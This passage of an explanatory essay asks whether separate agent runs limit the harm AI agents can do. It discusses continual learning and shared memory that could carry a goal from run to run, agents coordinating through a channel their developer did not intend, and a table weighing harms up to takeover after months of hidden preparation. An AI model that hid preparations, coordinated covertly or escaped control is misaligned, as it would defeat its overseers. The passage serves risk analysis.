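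All of these arguments assume that runs end. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI system called Agent-4 works as one continuous agent with connected memories, so almost any plan would fit within its run. Around the time of Claude 3.7 and o3, 1a3orn doubted that companies would build anything like this. 1a3orn argued that programmers want a model that they can restart and that behaves the same way this week as last, and that a model that keeps learning gets worse at some tasks as it gets better at others. 1a3orn also thought that nobody seemed to be working on it seriously, and called OpenAI's memory feature "mostly kind of a toy".

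1a3orn later added that companies don't really need to join contexts. If they did, an agent that ran many times longer than it ever had in training would be more likely to wander from its goal, though it might just become incoherent.

One person replied that companies could save earlier versions of a model. Another expected the pressure to win the AI race to outweigh the drawbacks, and memoryless copies to remain in use alongside a continuously learning system. A third expected models to share a store of memories and synchronise it every few weeks, though only some ways of synchronising would preserve a shared goal.

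The most far-reaching reply concerned continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. The separation between runs matters a great deal if nobody makes continual learning work, but AI companies are openly trying. If they succeed, one run's plan could reach the next through the weights or a shared memory, even if the run left no note and training instilled no hidden goal. The boundary between runs would then offer little protection, and ordinary use could produce the consistency across runs that some harms now require.

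Companies already join contexts within a job through compaction, so that part of 1a3orn's doubt now looks mistaken. But there is no public sign that any company runs all its work as a single continuous agent. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack were linked only because they had found a channel that OpenAI didn't intend them to have.

### What each class of harm needs

The answers below assume today's separate runs. "One run" includes anything that spreads from it without a further shared goal.

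| Harm | Could one run be enough? | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | yes, with permission to delete and no surviving copy | real deletions by agents, though the hosting company restored the best-documented one |
| Released information | yes | a real case in which others reused a method that an agent had published, but the method was harmless |
| Lost money | yes, with large payment or trading rights | Knight Capital's 45 minutes, without an AI agent |
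| Damaged networks | yes, if many machines share a weakness or accept the same update | SQL Slammer and CrowdStrike, without AI agents, and simulated attacks on undefended networks |
| Deaths by biological means | unlikely for the whole process, though one run could publish a dangerous method | a laboratory trial with novices and a harmless virus |
| Deaths through failures of life-critical equipment | possibly | no documented case or experiment |
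| Lasting loss of control through a sudden takeover | unlikely in a run of days, more plausible if a whole deployment is one episode | argument only, including that of Redwood Research |
| Lasting loss of control through months of hidden preparation | no, unless a standing task, shared memory or notes carry the aim from run to run | argument, plus experiments in which notes carried a goal between sessions |
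| Gradual loss of control through dependence on AI systems | no, but it needs no shared goal either | argument and expert judgement |
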